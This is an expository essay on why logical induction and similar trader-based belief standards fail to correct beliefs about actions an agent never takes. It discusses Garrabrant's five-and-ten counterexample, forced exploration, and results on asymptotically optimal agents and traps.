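# Why trader-based standards of belief leave beliefs about untaken actions unconstrained

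## Beliefs as market prices and bets that are called off

Under a betting standard of rational belief, we evaluate a person's beliefs by the bets they should consider fair. Someone who gives rain a probability of 60% should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If an opponent can guarantee a profit by buying and selling such tickets at that person's prices, the person's beliefs are inconsistent. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used the possibility of a Dutch book to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

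Newer theories apply the same idea to reasoners with limited time to think. In these theories, computer programs called traders bet against a reasoner's beliefs. The beliefs pass the test if no trader that runs fast enough can win unlimited money this way.

Standards of this kind can leave false beliefs about untaken actions uncorrected. A bet on an action's outcome ordinarily pays out only if the agent takes the action; otherwise both sides get their stakes back. An agent that expects an action to turn out badly may therefore avoid it and never lose money on that belief, however false it is. Researchers disagree about how to fix this and about whether such an agent is irrational.

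*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops the leading example of a trader-based standard, called logical induction. The argument about actions depends on some details of how this standard works.

### Uncertainty about logic

Most people do not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The definition of π already fixes the answer, so they need time to work it out rather than new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about, say, how a coin landed.

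Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every true mathematical statement, so the reasoner must already know all of mathematics.

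The classical Dutch book requirement has the same defect. A sensible person who has not computed the digit might give "it is a 7" a probability of 10%. An opponent who has computed it can make a sure profit by buying the ticket for 10 cents if the digit is a 7, or selling it for 10 cents if it is not. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Every finite reasoner therefore fails this test, so it cannot distinguish good finite reasoners from bad ones.

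Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by restricting the opponents to efficient programs and counting only winnings that grow without limit. A reasoner may lose money to somebody who knows more about π, but it may not keep losing without limit to such a program that has found a pattern in its mistakes.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Every day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in some formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as a trader wants at the published price. A price of 0.75 on a sentence stands for a 75% probability. What a given program will output is also a mathematical fact, so sentences like "this program outputs 10 on day n"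 have prices too, including when the program is the agent itself.

In the formal theory, the deductive process establishes which shares pay. It is a list of sentences that grows day by day and never drops an entry. In the standard example, the list contains, by day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the list could also include non-mathematical facts, such as the pixels of a webcam image. It could equally include what an agent did yesterday and what it earned.

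A trader is a program that reads the prices up to today and issues orders. If it buys three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sells two shares of another at 30 cents, it pays a net 60 cents. A trader counts as efficient if the time it needs to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. This condition deals with an old paradox, which arises for a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader buys that sentence below 50 cents and abruptly switches to selling at 50, the reasoner cannot set a price at which the trader makes no trade. If the trader has to pass smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

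Roughly, a trader exploits the market by making unlimited gains from a limited stake. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. Until the sentence appears on the deductive list, the trader has 50 cents at risk for each day that has passed. Once it appears, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents each further day.

The exact definition of exploitation uses plausible worlds. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, respects the words "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the list so far true. (It may contain a contradiction that the list does not yet rule out.) The trader's holdings on day n, including cash, have a value in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, collected over all days, have a lower bound but no upper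 bound. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the prices. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

Under this definition, holdings have value even when no share in them has paid out, which will matter for bets on actions. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for five dollars in all, and the list later establishes that at least one of the two sentences is true. The trader's shares are then worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world, even if neither sentence ever appears on the list.

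The other feature is that large gains in a single plausible world are enough to exploit the market, provided that losses stay limited in all of them. If the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute sinks towards zero, a trader can buy one share when the price falls below a half, another when it falls below a quarter, and so on. The trader never spends more than a dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. A world in which the sentence is true always remains plausible, so the trader's plausible worth has no upper limit. A logical inductor must therefore keep the long-run price of such a sentence above zero.

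Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, and each day looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. They acknowledge that it is far too slow for practical use. The criterion is attractive because so much follows from it. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process will not reach them until much later.

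The proofs of these results follow a common pattern. If the prices made some lasting mistake, a trader could profit from it again and again, so a logical inductor cannot make that mistake. The criterion gives no reason for a mistake to go away if no trader can profit from it.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor with every price on day 23 changed to zero is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited winnings. The criterion therefore offers no assurance to an agent that has one important decision to make on day 23.

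Garrabrant and colleagues anticipated this problem. They list among their algorithm's drawbacks that it is "not a decision-making algorithm", though by this they mean only that it cannot choose which questions deserve its computing time. More relevant to actions, they also admit that they cannot guarantee a logical inductor gives reasonable answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could say something sensible about what its falsity would entail, but after the proof, by strict logic, its falsity entails everything. If an agent is a deterministic program, then "the agent takes the other option" is also a false mathematical statement, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite earlier work that treats such statements as central to designing sound decision procedures. They offered logical induction as a theory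 of belief, so the difficulty arises only when someone wants to run an agent on its prices.

### Building a conditional bet

To choose between actions, an agent needs to estimate the outcome of each. A market can provide these estimates through conditional bets, which pay according to the outcome if a stated condition holds and return the stakes if it does not. Traders in the logical induction market can build conditional bets from ordinary shares, so the market needs no special contract for them.

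Let U be the agent's payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let a be the sentence that the agent takes a certain action. The quantity 1[a] equals 1 if a is true and 0 if it is false, so one unit of 1[a] is a share in a, with price P(a). One unit of the product U·1[a] pays U if the agent takes the action and nothing otherwise. Its price, E(U·1[a]), is the market's expected value for the product.

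If U can only be 0 or 1, a unit of U·1[a] is a share in the sentence "a is true and U = 1". For payoffs in between, a trader can buy a bundle of shares. With ten steps of precision, the bundle holds a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "U·1[a] is greater than 0", "U·1[a] is greater than 0.1", and so on up to 0.9. If the agent takes the action and earns 0.5, the first five sentences are true and the bundle pays 0.5. Finer steps give a closer match for values between tenths. Garrabrant and colleagues use this construction to define the expected value of an uncertain quantity.

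Now let a trader buy one unit of U·1[a] and sell q units of 1[a]. The two holdings together pay

U·1[a] − q·1[a] = 1[a](U − q).

If the agent takes the action, the trader gets U − q, as if it had agreed to pay q for the payoff. If the agent does not take the action, the bet is called off and the whole position pays zero.

What should q be? Setting up the position costs E(U·1[a]) for the part bought and brings in q·P(a) for the part sold. The bet is fair by the market's own prices when these amounts cancel, which gives

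q = E(U·1[a]) / P(a).

This is the standard formula for a conditional expectation. When U can only be 0 or 1, it gives the conditional probability that U is 1, which is the probability that U is 1 and the condition holds, divided by the probability that the condition holds.

Suppose the market gives the action a probability of 0.1 and prices U·1[a] at 0.02. Then q = 0.2, so the market estimates that the action would earn the agent 0.2. Suppose also that the action would in fact earn 1. A trader who knows this buys one unit of U·1[a] for 2 cents and sells 0.2 units of 1[a] for 2 cents, so the position costs nothing.

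| | One unit of U·1[a], bought | 0.2 units of 1[a], sold | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the action | +1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Agent does not take it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The market's error is 0.8 in both rows, but the trader profits from it in only one. If the same situation recurs at the same prices, the trader wins 0.8 each time the agent takes the action and nothing otherwise.

A unit of U·1[a] can never be worth more than a unit of 1[a], so when P(a) = 0, a coherent market prices both at zero and q becomes 0/0. Every value of q then gives the bet a net price of zero, because both sides of the position are free. The market prices therefore provide no estimate of what the action would earn. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt a convention that sets every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has probability zero. They do this to keep their theorems tidy, and they tell readers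 they can ignore it. The convention would not help an agent, because "the payoff is 0" and "the payoff is 1" would both have probability 1 given an action that the market has ruled out.

The estimate is also very sensitive to price when P(a) is small. If P(a) is 0.001, a price of 0.0002 for U·1[a] gives an estimate of 0.2, and a price of 0.0007 gives 0.7, so a price change of 0.0005 moves the agent's view of the action from poor to good.

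The earlier result about sinking prices does not help with an agent that decides repeatedly. That result requires a logical inductor to keep the price of an unrefuted sentence above zero, but each round has its own sentence, "the agent takes the action in round n", and once the agent has acted, the deductive list can record what it did. If the agent did something else, that round's conditional bet is worth zero in every plausible world from then on. The world in which the trader would have been proved right no longer counts in the trader's favour.

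### Choosing by conditional expectation

An agent could choose the option with the highest fair price q. It would then be following evidential decision theory, which values an action by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The rival view, causal decision theory, values an action by what it causes.

Evidential and causal decision theory give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the chooser would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 conditional on taking only the opaque box and $11,000 conditional on taking both, so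 evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and taking both brings in $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

An agent that uses conditional expectations can run into trouble even without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Both decision theories recommend the ten if the agent has the right beliefs about what each choice would yield. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the case in *Embedded Agency* to show how hard it can be for an agent to have those beliefs when it is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent may be able to work out its own behaviour in advance. If it is certain that it will not take one of the bills, calculating the expected value of taking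 that bill gives 0/0.

The agent can also reason its way to the wrong bill. *5 and 10*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal version. The agent supposes that it will take the five. Because it knows that it always takes the most money, it infers that the five must be worth more than the ten, and concludes that it should take the five. The agent's mistake is to keep believing "I choose what is best" while considering a choice that is not best. Formal logic does not rule out conclusions of this kind, because it counts an if-sentence as true whenever its condition is false. The sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is therefore true whenever the agent does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such conclusions spurious counterfactuals, and observe that one of them may cause an agent to avoid the action that would have shown it to be false.

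The market version requires no error in reasoning. Suppose payoffs are scaled so that the ten-dollar bill is worth 1 and the five-dollar bill 0.5. If the conditional bet on the five has a fair price of 0.5, which is correct, and the bet on the ten has a fair price of 0.2, as in the worked case, an agent that compares the two takes the five. The traders may never correct the lower price. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor with which such an agent ends up taking the five forever.

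## How a logical inductor can avoid the better option forever

Garrabrant's example is a five-and-ten problem that repeats every day. On day n, an agent outputs a number Aₙ, either 5 or 10, and receives a payoff of Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the five is again worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices for that day to calculate the expected value of Uₙ conditional on each option. It takes the five if the estimate for the five is strictly higher, and otherwise takes the ten.

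We might hope this agent takes the ten on all but a few early days, because the payoffs never change and logical inductors learn far harder patterns.

### One trader with most of the money

Garrabrant's counterexample adapts the algorithm from Garrabrant and colleagues, which combines all efficient traders into one large trader. The algorithm works through a list of these traders, gives each one limited budgets and scales down the trades of those further along the list. It then chooses prices that limit the large trader's gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which keeps the total below a dollar. The large trader contains a scaled-down copy of each efficient trader, so if one of them could exploit the prices, the large trader could too.

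Garrabrant adds one trader, the enforcing trader, that starts with most of the wealth. The algorithm now chooses prices at which the large trader and the enforcing trader together gain less than a dollar. The enforcing trader cannot lose more than it started with, so the large trader's gains still have an upper limit, and no efficient trader exploits the market. The prices therefore form a logical inductor whatever the enforcing trader does with its money.

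In the original algorithm, the scaled budgets of the ordinary traders add up to $2. Joint gains stay below $1, so if the enforcing trader loses nothing, the ordinary traders can never hold more than $3 between them. Suppose the enforcing trader starts with $27.

It spends this money on conditional bets. It buys bets on the payoff of the five whenever their price is below 0.5 and sells them whenever it is above, which holds the estimate for the five near 0.5. It also sells bets on the payoff of the ten at any price above 0. Suppose that all the other traders correctly believe that the ten is worth 1 and stake their whole $3 on it. A buyer at price q can lose q per unit, so $3 covers 3/q units. The seller can lose 1 − q per unit, so $27 covers 27/(1 − q) units. Supply and demand match when

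3/q = 27/(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.1. The estimate for the ten equals the fraction of the money that backs it. A richer enforcing trader would bring the estimate closer to 0, and any trader with more than half the money can keep it below 0.5.

The agent compares 0.5 with 0.1 and takes the five. The table shows what the enforcing trader does over two days, with some small trades on the five added for illustration.

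| Day | Bet | Enforcing trader's position | Settlement after the agent takes the five | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoff of the five | Buys 4 units at 0.50 | 4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | $27 |
| 1 | Payoff of the ten | Sells 30 units at 0.10 | Called off, stakes returned | $27 |
| 2 | Payoff of the five | Sells 2 units at 0.50 | 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | $27 |
| 2 | Payoff of the ten | Sells 30 units at 0.10 | Called off, stakes returned | $27 |

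The enforcing trader loses nothing when its bets on the five are settled, because its price for them is correct. Its price for the ten is badly wrong, but the agent never takes the ten, so those bets are never settled. The same $27 can back both kinds of bet because the agent takes only one bill. On day 3 the enforcing trader has all its money back and can make the same bets again. If the agent took the ten just once, the enforcing trader would lose 30 × 0.9 = $27, which is all its money.

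Garrabrant notes that the deductive process must establish what the agent did and earned in time for the next day's trading. If that takes longer, the enforcing trader's stakes stay tied up, and it can use the trick only on days far enough apart for each bet to lapse before the next begins. The agent then makes the mistake on those days.

The example also requires that the statement "if the agent takes the ten, its payoff is 1" not yet be on the deductive list when the traders bet. Once it is on the list, a trader who buys bets on the ten cannot lose in any plausible world, so a small budget no longer limits its bets. A proof of this statement is easy to find when the payoff is as simple as Aₙ/10, so the example is more convincing as a model of choices whose payoffs the agent has to learn from experience. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a remedy that relies on proofs of this kind.

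### A trader who backs the better option

A trader whose program correctly assumes that the ten pays 1 makes no money from this. Each day it stakes its $3 on 30 units at 0.10, but the agent takes the five, so the trader gets its $3 back. After a thousand days of correct bets, it still has $3.

While a bet is open, the trader gains $27 in the plausible worlds in which the agent takes the ten, but those worlds are no longer plausible by the next day. Its plausible gains therefore never exceed $27, so they do not amount to exploitation. The trader also cannot build up a larger stake by being right about other subjects, because the ordinary traders' combined wealth cannot exceed $3.

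A cleverer trade makes money whichever option the agent takes. Let a be the sentence that the agent takes the ten, and suppose the market gives a a probability of 1%. If the expectation of U conditional on a is 0.1, one unit of U·1[a] costs 0.1 cents. The trader buys one unit and sells one share in a for one cent. If the agent takes the ten, the trader receives a dollar on the unit and pays a dollar on the share. If the agent takes the five, both are worthless. The trader keeps 0.9 cents in either case.

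This money comes from the market's overestimate of the chance that the agent takes the ten. A trader with no information about payoffs could sell the share in a and keep the whole cent. Such sales drive the price of a towards zero, and the income shrinks with it. The total income must also stay finite, because otherwise a trader selling one share a day would exploit the market.

Meanwhile the estimate for the ten can stay at 0.1. The agent computes this estimate by dividing the price of U·1[a] by the price of 1[a]. These have the same value when the ten pays 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices come to respect linear relations like this one. The difference between the two prices must therefore shrink to zero. But if both prices go to zero, their difference does too, even if the first remains a tenth of the second, so the theorem does not constrain the ratio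 the agent uses.

#### Selling the bet before it lapses

In an ordinary market, a trader can profit before settlement by buying an underpriced asset and selling it once others notice that it is underpriced. The trader in the example above can't do this, because each bet lapses by the next day. If the outcome took longer to appear on the deductive list, the trader could try to resell.

Suppose it buys a conditional bet on the ten at 0.1, and the market's estimate later rises to 0.9 while the outcome is still open. The position pays 1[a](U − 0.1), so its market value is now

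P(a) × (0.9 − 0.1).

If P(a) is 0.01, that comes to 0.8 cents per unit. The market's own estimate now agrees with the trader, but the trader earns only a hundredth of the correction because a buyer will not pay much for a bet that will almost certainly be called off.

This profit shrinks over time. If the agent never takes the ten, the sentences "the agent takes the ten on day n" are all refutable and easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's day-n price for the nth sentence in such a sequence tends to zero, and a related theorem keeps the price low on later days. They also prove that the gap between today's price for such a sentence and the inductor's expectation of its later price tends to zero, so today's price already includes most of any predictable rise. The trader also has to find a buyer at 0.9 while the enforcing trader is offering the same bet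 for much less.

If the price of a single sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could profit from every swing by buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that each sentence's price converges. The argument doesn't apply to bets on the ten, because each day's bet concerns a new sentence and soon lapses, so a trader has no such series of swings to exploit. The market still meets the logical induction criterion, so no efficient trader can make unbounded gains from resale while keeping its losses bounded.

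### Which conditional beliefs the criterion constrains

Garrabrant claims that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the five forever. Others lead it to take the ten. For example, if most of the money belongs to a trader that keeps the estimate for the ten near 1 and the estimate for the five near 0.5, the agent takes the ten every day. The bets on the ten are settled, and this trader loses nothing either. Both markets meet the criterion, so an agent's designer who knows only that the prices come from a logical inductor can't tell which bill the agent will take.

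The criterion does constrain beliefs about actions that the agent keeps taking. Suppose the market keeps valuing an action at 0.2 although it always earns 1, and the agent takes it in one round out of ten. The combination U·1[a] − 0.2 × 1[a] then has a price of zero every day. Its true value is 0.8 in a tenth of the rounds and zero in the rest, or 0.08 on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, when outcomes become known promptly, the average gap between price and true value tends to zero for combinations of this kind. The estimate of 0.2 therefore cannot persist. The theorem also covers averages over a subset of rounds, if an efficient rule can select them from the prices and selects infinitely many. Overestimates in one recognisable kind of round therefore cannot cancel out underestimates in another.

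Because the payoff is so regular, a trader who bets at 0.2 every day wins without limit if the agent takes the action on infinitely many days, even if the frequency of those days falls to zero. An error that never changes can therefore survive only if the agent eventually stops taking the action for good.

Errors confined to particular rounds are harder to remove. Suppose the agent takes the ten on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and takes the five on all other days. An efficient trader can work out this schedule, so the enforcing trader can stay out of the market on the scheduled days and hold the price down on the others, when its bets still lapse. The market's estimates end up correct for the scheduled days and false for the rest. Garrabrant's version of forced exploration, which makes the agent try every action now and then, therefore uses pseudorandom timing that traders cannot easily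 predict.

### Dividing by a probability that shrinks to zero

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result about conditional probabilities. Conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a fixed sentence produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. The result extends to a growing list of sentences, where day n's prices are conditional on the first n of them. One can therefore start with a logical inductor that has no axioms, condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and obtain a logical inductor for arithmetic.

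An agent that compares its options uses conditional probabilities differently. On day n it supposes that it takes the ten on day n, and the next day it replaces this supposition with a new one. If it never takes the ten, each supposition contradicts something the deductive list will eventually contain. Adding such a supposition as an axiom produces an inconsistent theory, which eventually leaves no plausible worlds in which to value a trader's holdings. The theorem still applies, but it no longer constrains the agent's beliefs about what the ten would have paid.

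Early conditional probabilities can be strange even when the condition is consistent. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market's prices do not yet reflect how "and" works for two particular sentences. On day 17, the price of "both are true" is 0.12 and the price of the second sentence alone is 0.01. Dividing gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%. The market has unlimited time to correct such mistakes about a fixed sentence, but a supposition about day n matters to the agent only on day n.

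The conditional expectation becomes extremely sensitive to small price changes as P(a) shrinks. Suppose P(a) = 0.000001 and the payoff is either 0 or 1. If the price of "the agent takes the ten and the payoff is 1" rises from 0 to 0.000001 (a ten-thousandth of a cent per share), the conditional expectation goes from 0 to 1.

*Counterfactual Induction*, which proposes a variant of logical induction for reasoning about impossible situations, gives this as a reason to avoid ordinary conditional probabilities. A logical inductor learns to give false statements extremely low prices long before anyone could disprove them. Traders can then distort the probabilities conditional on those statements with very little money. An agent that learns to predict its own actions better can therefore end up with less reliable estimates of its alternatives.

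Other models of bounded reasoning have the same difficulty. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay critical of forced exploration, cites a theorem about optimal estimators, which are efficient algorithms whose guesses no other efficient algorithm can noticeably improve. Dividing the estimate for a joint event by the estimate for the condition gives a good conditional estimate, but the error grows as the condition becomes less probable. An error of 0.0001 in the joint estimate adds 0.0002 to the conditional estimate if the condition has probability 0.5, and 0.1 if it has probability 0.001. The theorem's bound is therefore useful for uncommon conditions but becomes worthless as their probability approaches zero.

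### The objection that the rich trader is contrived

A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether the example of a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the underlying difficulty. Nobody would deliberately give most of the market's money to a trader that makes the better option look worse, so the example might have little bearing on logical inductors that people would want to build.

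Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to use something like worst-case analysis, such as assuming a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he called that a difficult question. Part of his reason was a worry that if a predictor weighs all computable hypotheses by simplicity, some simple hypotheses might predict well until a critical moment and then mislead it.

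The published algorithm allows the worst case. It gives half of the starting money to the first trader on its list, a quarter to the second, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that every efficient trader appear on the list at least once. A list with the enforcing trader in all of the first ten places would give it more than 99.9% of the starting money, and the theorems would still hold. This shows that the criterion permits the failure, but not how often a sensibly chosen list would produce it.

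*Musings on Exploration* compares the enforcing trader with a known failure of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can leave AIXI nearly convinced from the start that any departure from a certain course of action leads to hell. It then never departs, so it never learns that the belief is false. An agent can therefore get stuck this way without any traders.

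The essay nevertheless treats false fears of this kind as a fairly minor concern, arguing that an agent can usually find evidence elsewhere. People can learn what a full nuclear exchange would do from small tests and models, without starting one. A hypothesis in which the laws of nature change only when the agent performs one particular action also needs a longer program, so it starts with less weight.

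This reassurance works better for AIXI than for a market. A hypothesis in AIXI has to predict everything the agent observes, so it loses weight if it is wrong about small tests. A trader can bet on a single question. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as a strength of their framework, because a trader can then contribute what it knows about one question without modeling the whole world. The enforcing trader bets only on the five and the ten, so it loses no money on evidence from elsewhere, even though that evidence may lead other traders to bet that the ten is worth more.

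The same commenter suggested that whenever the agent faces a decision, the designer could add traders with enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. The commenter hoped that the enforcing trader would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat answered that raising the probability is not enough, because the enforcing trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

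Suppose the new traders hold the probability of the ten at 20%. The enforcing trader can still keep the conditional expectation at 0.1 by holding the price of U·1[a] at 0.02. The agent still takes the five, and the bets on the ten still lapse. The higher probability makes the estimate less sensitive to small price changes. But because the agent never takes the ten, the traders who support that probability lose 20 cents on every share they buy, and somebody has to keep replacing their money. If somebody did so forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by selling one share a day at 20 cents, and the market would no longer be a logical inductor.

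## The view that the agent must try every action

The enforcing trader in Garrabrant's example keeps its money only because the agent never takes the ten. Forced exploration is a rule that makes the agent take every action with some minimum frequency, whatever it expects. Under this rule, bets on every action settle from time to time, and a trader who holds a false price on any action loses money when those bets settle.

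A designer can make the agent try every action without knowing what the actions yield or which traders hold the money. Because every action keeps some minimum probability, this also limits the errors that come from dividing by very small probabilities. Trials at unpredictable times work like a randomised experiment, since nothing that traders can foresee separates the days with a trial from the days without one. Even *Musings on Exploration*, which opposes forced exploration, accepts that such experiments are key to learning what causes what. Some designs for decision markets, where bets on each option guide the choice among them, use random choice for the same reason.

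### Garrabrant's exploring agent

Garrabrant ties the trials to the market's own predictions. Let ε be a small number such as 0.01. On day n, the agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If P(Aₙ = 5) is below ε, take the five.
2. If P(Aₙ = 10) is below ε, take the ten.
3. If the estimate for the five is higher than the estimate for the ten, take the five.
4. Otherwise, take the ten.

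Under the first two rules, the agent takes an action if the market has almost ruled it out. Suppose the enforcing trader at first holds the estimate for the ten at 0.1, so that the third rule favours the five. If the price of a share in "the agent takes the ten today" is below one cent, the agent takes the ten and the share pays a dollar. If the price is one cent or more, the agent takes the five and the share is worthless. Traders could therefore make a steady profit if the price stayed clearly on one side of a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for a self-referential sentence of this kind converges to the threshold, which here is one cent. The price has to dip below a cent on about 1% of days, and no efficient trader can predict which days these will be. If it dipped more often, traders could profit by buying at a cent, and if it dipped less often, they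 could profit by selling.

On those days the agent takes the ten. The enforcing trader loses all its money on the first of them. It could sit out the trials if they followed a predictable schedule, but it can't tell when they will come. Any other trader that keeps the price well below 1 also runs out of money eventually. The estimate for the ten rises to 1, the estimate for the five settles at 0.5, and the fourth rule makes the agent normally take the ten. The first rule still makes it take the five on about 1% of days. It gets 0.5 less on those days, so it averages 0.995 a day instead of 1.

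Garrabrant's exact claim is slightly weaker than "about 1% of days". He claims that the lower density of fives is at most ε, which means the running share of fives keeps returning to about ε or less, though it might rise in between.

A designer could reduce the loss from trials by making them rarer over time. If the chance of a trial on day n is 1/n, the agent makes about 14 trials in the first million days. The number of trials still grows without limit, which is enough to remove a fixed false price, and the average daily loss from trials falls toward zero.

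### Trials the agent cannot undo

Garrabrant himself calls it an obvious problem that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Some actions, called traps, do damage that nobody can undo. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore would eventually press. If the agent has a 1% chance of pressing the button each round, the chance that it has pressed it is 63% after 100 rounds and over 99% after 500.

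Rarer trials do not solve this. With a chance of 1/n on day n, the agent is still certain to press the button eventually. If the chance is 1/n² from day 2, the agent has an even chance of never pressing it. But then it also has an even chance of never trying a harmless action that it wrongly fears, and the false price of that action may never lose anyone money.

*Musings on Exploration* lists other actions that an agent should not try, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground and overwriting its own source code with random bits. It also points out that the usual setting for agents based on logical induction cannot represent such cases, because each round has a separate payoff and a disaster in one round does not reduce what the agent can earn in later rounds. Garrabrant's result about the ten therefore holds in a world without traps.

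#### Exploring enough and acting well

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents whose environment may follow any deterministic computable rule. Each reward is between 0 and 1 and can depend on everything the agent has done so far, and the agent never gets a fresh start. They called an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as the best policy could from the same point onwards. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to do this only on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

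Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy meets the strong standard if the agent discounts later rewards in any computable way. Their proof uses an agent that can go up or down. In a first environment, going up always gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by a factor of 0.9. An agent then loses more than a quarter of the value available to it by going down three times in a row, so an agent that meets the standard must stop doing this at some time T.

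A second environment matches the first until T. After T, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent never goes down three times in a row, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment, and it never earns more than 0.5. An agent that went down at every step from T onwards would earn a discounted average of about 0.8.

This is the same problem as the untaken ten, except that the untaken option is now a sequence of actions. An agent can try "down" on any number of separate days and learn nothing about what happens when it chooses "down" three times in a row.

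The weak standard is easier to meet, but only for some agents. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that meets it for a constant discount such as 0.9. At step n, with probability 1/n, the policy starts a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. The rest of the time, it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that fits all its observations so far. The bursts grow long enough to include any sequence of actions that matters to an agent with this discount, but they become so rare that the average loss from them goes to zero.

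The balance fails if the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, half of what the agent cares about at step t lies beyond step 2t. To test an option properly, it would have to explore from step t to step 2t, and do this repeatedly. These tests take up too much of its time for the losses from them to average out, so no policy meets even the weak standard.

No deterministic computer program meets the weak standard either, under any discounting. For any such program, some environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something other than what the program would do, and 0 otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very worrying, because such an environment is about as complex as the program and real environments are not usually built to defeat a particular agent.

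Neither standard protects the agent from traps, because both compare it with the best policy from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, since every policy does equally badly there. An agent that pressed Demski's button could meet both standards.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof covers policies that fix one action for each history. It does not apply to Inq, which decides at random whether to explore and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more.

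Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1. They also observe that simple random trials are often not enough to learn a general environment. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can miss something visible only once every 2ᵗ steps.

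Suppose the agent keeps reaching recognisable situations in which a certain short sequence of actions would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. An agent that explores enough will keep trying that sequence until it is destroyed. It can avoid destruction only if such situations stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated in that case, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself. Their proof assumes that the agent cannot secure nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that could do this would be able to stop exploring.

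#### Leaving the trials to someone else

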